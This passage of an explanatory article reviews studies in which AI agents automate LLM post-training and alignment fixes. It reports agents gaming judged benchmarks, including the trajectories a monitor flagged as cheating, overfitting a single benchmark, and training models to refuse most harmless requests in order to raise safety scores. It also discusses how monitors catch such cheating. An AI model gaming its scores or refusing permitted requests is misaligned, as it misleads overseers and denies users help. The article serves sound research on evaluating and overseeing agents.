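| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 34.7 | 30.9 | 11.4 | 92.0 | 39.0 |
| Official models | 70.2 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 85.0 | 51.1 |

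The best writing score rose from about 10 in March to almost 37 because the agents improved. The time limit had not changed, so neither the limit nor the use of a judge can have been the main obstacle in March. Kimi K3 reversed the expected pattern, with the best writing score in the table but only 9.7 on function calling, which a program checks.

The two judged tasks carry about 27% of the weight in the overall score and supplied about 30% of TrainExplorer's gain over Opus 4.6, so their scores improved roughly in step with the rest. But the benchmark includes no human ratings of the writing. Agents may have taught the models to write better stories, to write at the length and in the style that GPT-5-mini prefers, or both.

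TrainExplorer also tests parts of its system separately, but only on Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest base model, so these results are not comparable with the averages above. On that model, the full system scored 37.8 overall and 27.7 on writing. The system normally changes one part of the training pipeline at a time, so that a change in score can be attributed to that part. Without this restriction, the writing score fell to 17.2. The March runs of Opus 4.6 varied by about five points on writing, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

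Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, report scores for each base model separately. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 36.4, ranging from 34.3 on Qwen3-1.7B to 40.7 on SmolLM3-3B. They used a less powerful GPU and downloaded useful datasets in advance, so small differences between their scores and TrainExplorer's mean little.

Gao and colleagues also built 281 practice tasks for training research agents, removing tasks scored by a language-model judge if repeated verdicts varied substantially. Their cheaper test, PostTrainBench-Lite, follows a setting that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 and keeps four of the original seven tasks, all checked by a program. Researchers who need a dependable signal for agents still tend to prefer exact checks, although judged tasks with stable verdicts can stay in the practice set.

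### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the argument on ten safety failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination and privacy violations. For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each run.

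For each benchmark, the score was

gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this value over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 36%, although the ordinary average is 50%. If a method failed to improve on even one benchmark, its score was zero. An agent therefore gained little from exploiting the weaknesses of one benchmark.

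Some of the benchmarks use a rule for scoring, such as text matching, and others use a language model to grade an answer or a whole conversation. The agents working on jailbreaks raised their score partly on HarmBench. For that benchmark, Chen and colleagues accept a stronger commercial judge in place of the original classifier after checking that it reproduces the grading. The held-out jailbreak test was StrongREJECT, with its rubric grader. In the hallucination suite, a fine-tuned detector grades RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to a source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the final Petri audits.

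On jailbreaks, a language model therefore graded the agents' target, the held-out test and the audit, so an error common to language-model judges could affect all three. However, the agents could not train on Claude's answers, so the resulting models had little chance to pick up a style that a Claude judge might favour.

### Whether the gains carried over

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Some of these tests closely resembled the originals. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues held out other games from the same benchmark. The Petri audits differed more, because the auditor invented new scenarios. In these audits, the selected methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger.

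These results depended on having several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second.

In a repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks, three teams were each scored on a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but its best method produced almost no average change on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not seen. A separate check for needless refusals was essential because StrongREJECT scores alone favored methods that refused too many harmless requests. Methods that failed the check closed 95.2% of the gap on that benchmark, against 43.1% for those that passed. One of the failing methods produced a model that complied with only about 6% of harmless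 requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

Twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B on ten kinds of harm at once, using scores from Petri's judge. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check, and the best version that passed reached 21.6. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. The judge was a usable guide because Chen and colleagues had foreseen that refusing too much was the easiest way to exploit it and had included a check for this.

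Their check on general ability was looser. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's, so drops of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores on IFEval fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop could be noise, but all ten scores would rarely fall by chance.

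A higher leaderboard score also stopped predicting a better audit beyond a certain point. Petri's judge rates harm from 1 to 10. On deception, it gave the untrained model 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, it gave them 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The audit scores may have levelled off because of mild over-optimisation, or because the small models were already as safe as 30 minutes of training could make them. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of the two failures, too few to tell these explanations apart.

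### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, who proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents needed only one method that did both to beat the humans.

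According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over the human proposals, while the agents' figure is the average best result of several runs. Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, also according to the summary. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model towards its own honest answers. The agents' advantage may have come mostly from being able to test and refine their methods.

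In a fairer test of human ideas, the agents used them as starting points. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not. This suggests that human starting ideas add little once there is a good way to score results. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

### Why "well-characterized"

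The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a bolder title than the arXiv version. In the blog version, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the arXiv version, they referred instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because language models grade some of them.

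The term "well-characterized" fits the limits that Chen and colleagues place on their results. All ten failures already had public benchmarks or could be tested with an auditing tool. An agent has no score to improve if a failure is new or so rare that nobody has built a test for it. Some failures may also appear only in work that lasts days, where each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes of training.

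In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the Petri audit, which was also used for the final comparison. The comparison therefore favours Sonnet 5, unless Anthropic had also tuned the released model to Petri.

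### An agent that writes its own tests

In PostTrainBench and the alignment study, people chose the benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, guesses which kinds of request trigger it, and writes harmful requests together with harmless lookalikes. It then fine-tunes the model on some of these and tests it on others, including kinds of request that it kept out of training. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the answers. The judge's prompt states whether each request is unsafe and what a good response would do, which makes judging easier.

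The agent aimed for a failure rate below 5% with at most a one-point loss on capability tests, while keeping needless refusals low. Qwen-2.5-7B came close on sycophancy, failing on 5.3% of the agent's own held-out requests. Zhang and colleagues also ran an outside sycophancy test, on which the rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure different things, so their results need not match, but the agent's test alone would have made the problem look almost solved. On an outside test of political neutrality, where higher is better, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed within a point in both cases.

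The result was much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy fell by only a little over two points. This model lost general ability easily, so the agent made 85% of the training data ordinary examples. Even with the judge's feedback, the agent could not avoid the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving general ability.

### Checking the runs and building the measures

Agents produce more work than people can easily check. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to rerun, so each agent had to describe its method before seeing a result, and a second monitor compared the description with the code.

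After the runs, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor searched the agents' full trajectories for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 (2.4%), and no confirmed attempt became a reported method. More trajectories may have involved cheating, because the monitor is also a language model and can miss things. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to be visible in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

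Other researchers who have run teams of agents on alignment projects report similar problems. The agents' reports become harder to understand as a run goes on, and a rising score can make it hard to notice that the work no longer serves the researcher's purpose. Open-ended writing tasks graded by a judge seem especially vulnerable, because an agent can raise the score without improving the text much.

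Supporters of early automation can argue that a judge doesn't have to be right every time, because random errors leave the order of methods intact and an agent can run many more evaluations than a person can. The alignment study supports this, since methods found with imperfect scores also worked in new scenarios. But the search also relied on several benchmarks per failure, a hidden test and a refusal check, all designed by people. Before admitting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the test provoked the intended behaviour. At two minutes per item, this takes less than two hours per benchmark, so a small amount of human work can determine whether the result is meaningful.

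Agents can also try to build benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 created tests for research agents and revised them over ten rounds. Working alone, it produced a test that was too easy to distinguish strong models, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98.0 out of 100. When a human told it in one sentence to test whether a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the resulting benchmark. With a detailed human specification and a chosen set of sources, the score fell to 65.9. On a second topic, whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed, the detailed specification helped less, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4.

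A low score can also mean that a test is broken. Li and colleagues therefore had a judge check each benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and it found problems such as answers leaking into the supporting files. But the judge was Muse Spark 1.1, the same model that built the benchmarks, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. The unaided condition was a single run of ten tasks on a topic the agent chose, so the comparison with human direction is rough. Li and colleagues expect unaided agents to improve as models get stronger.
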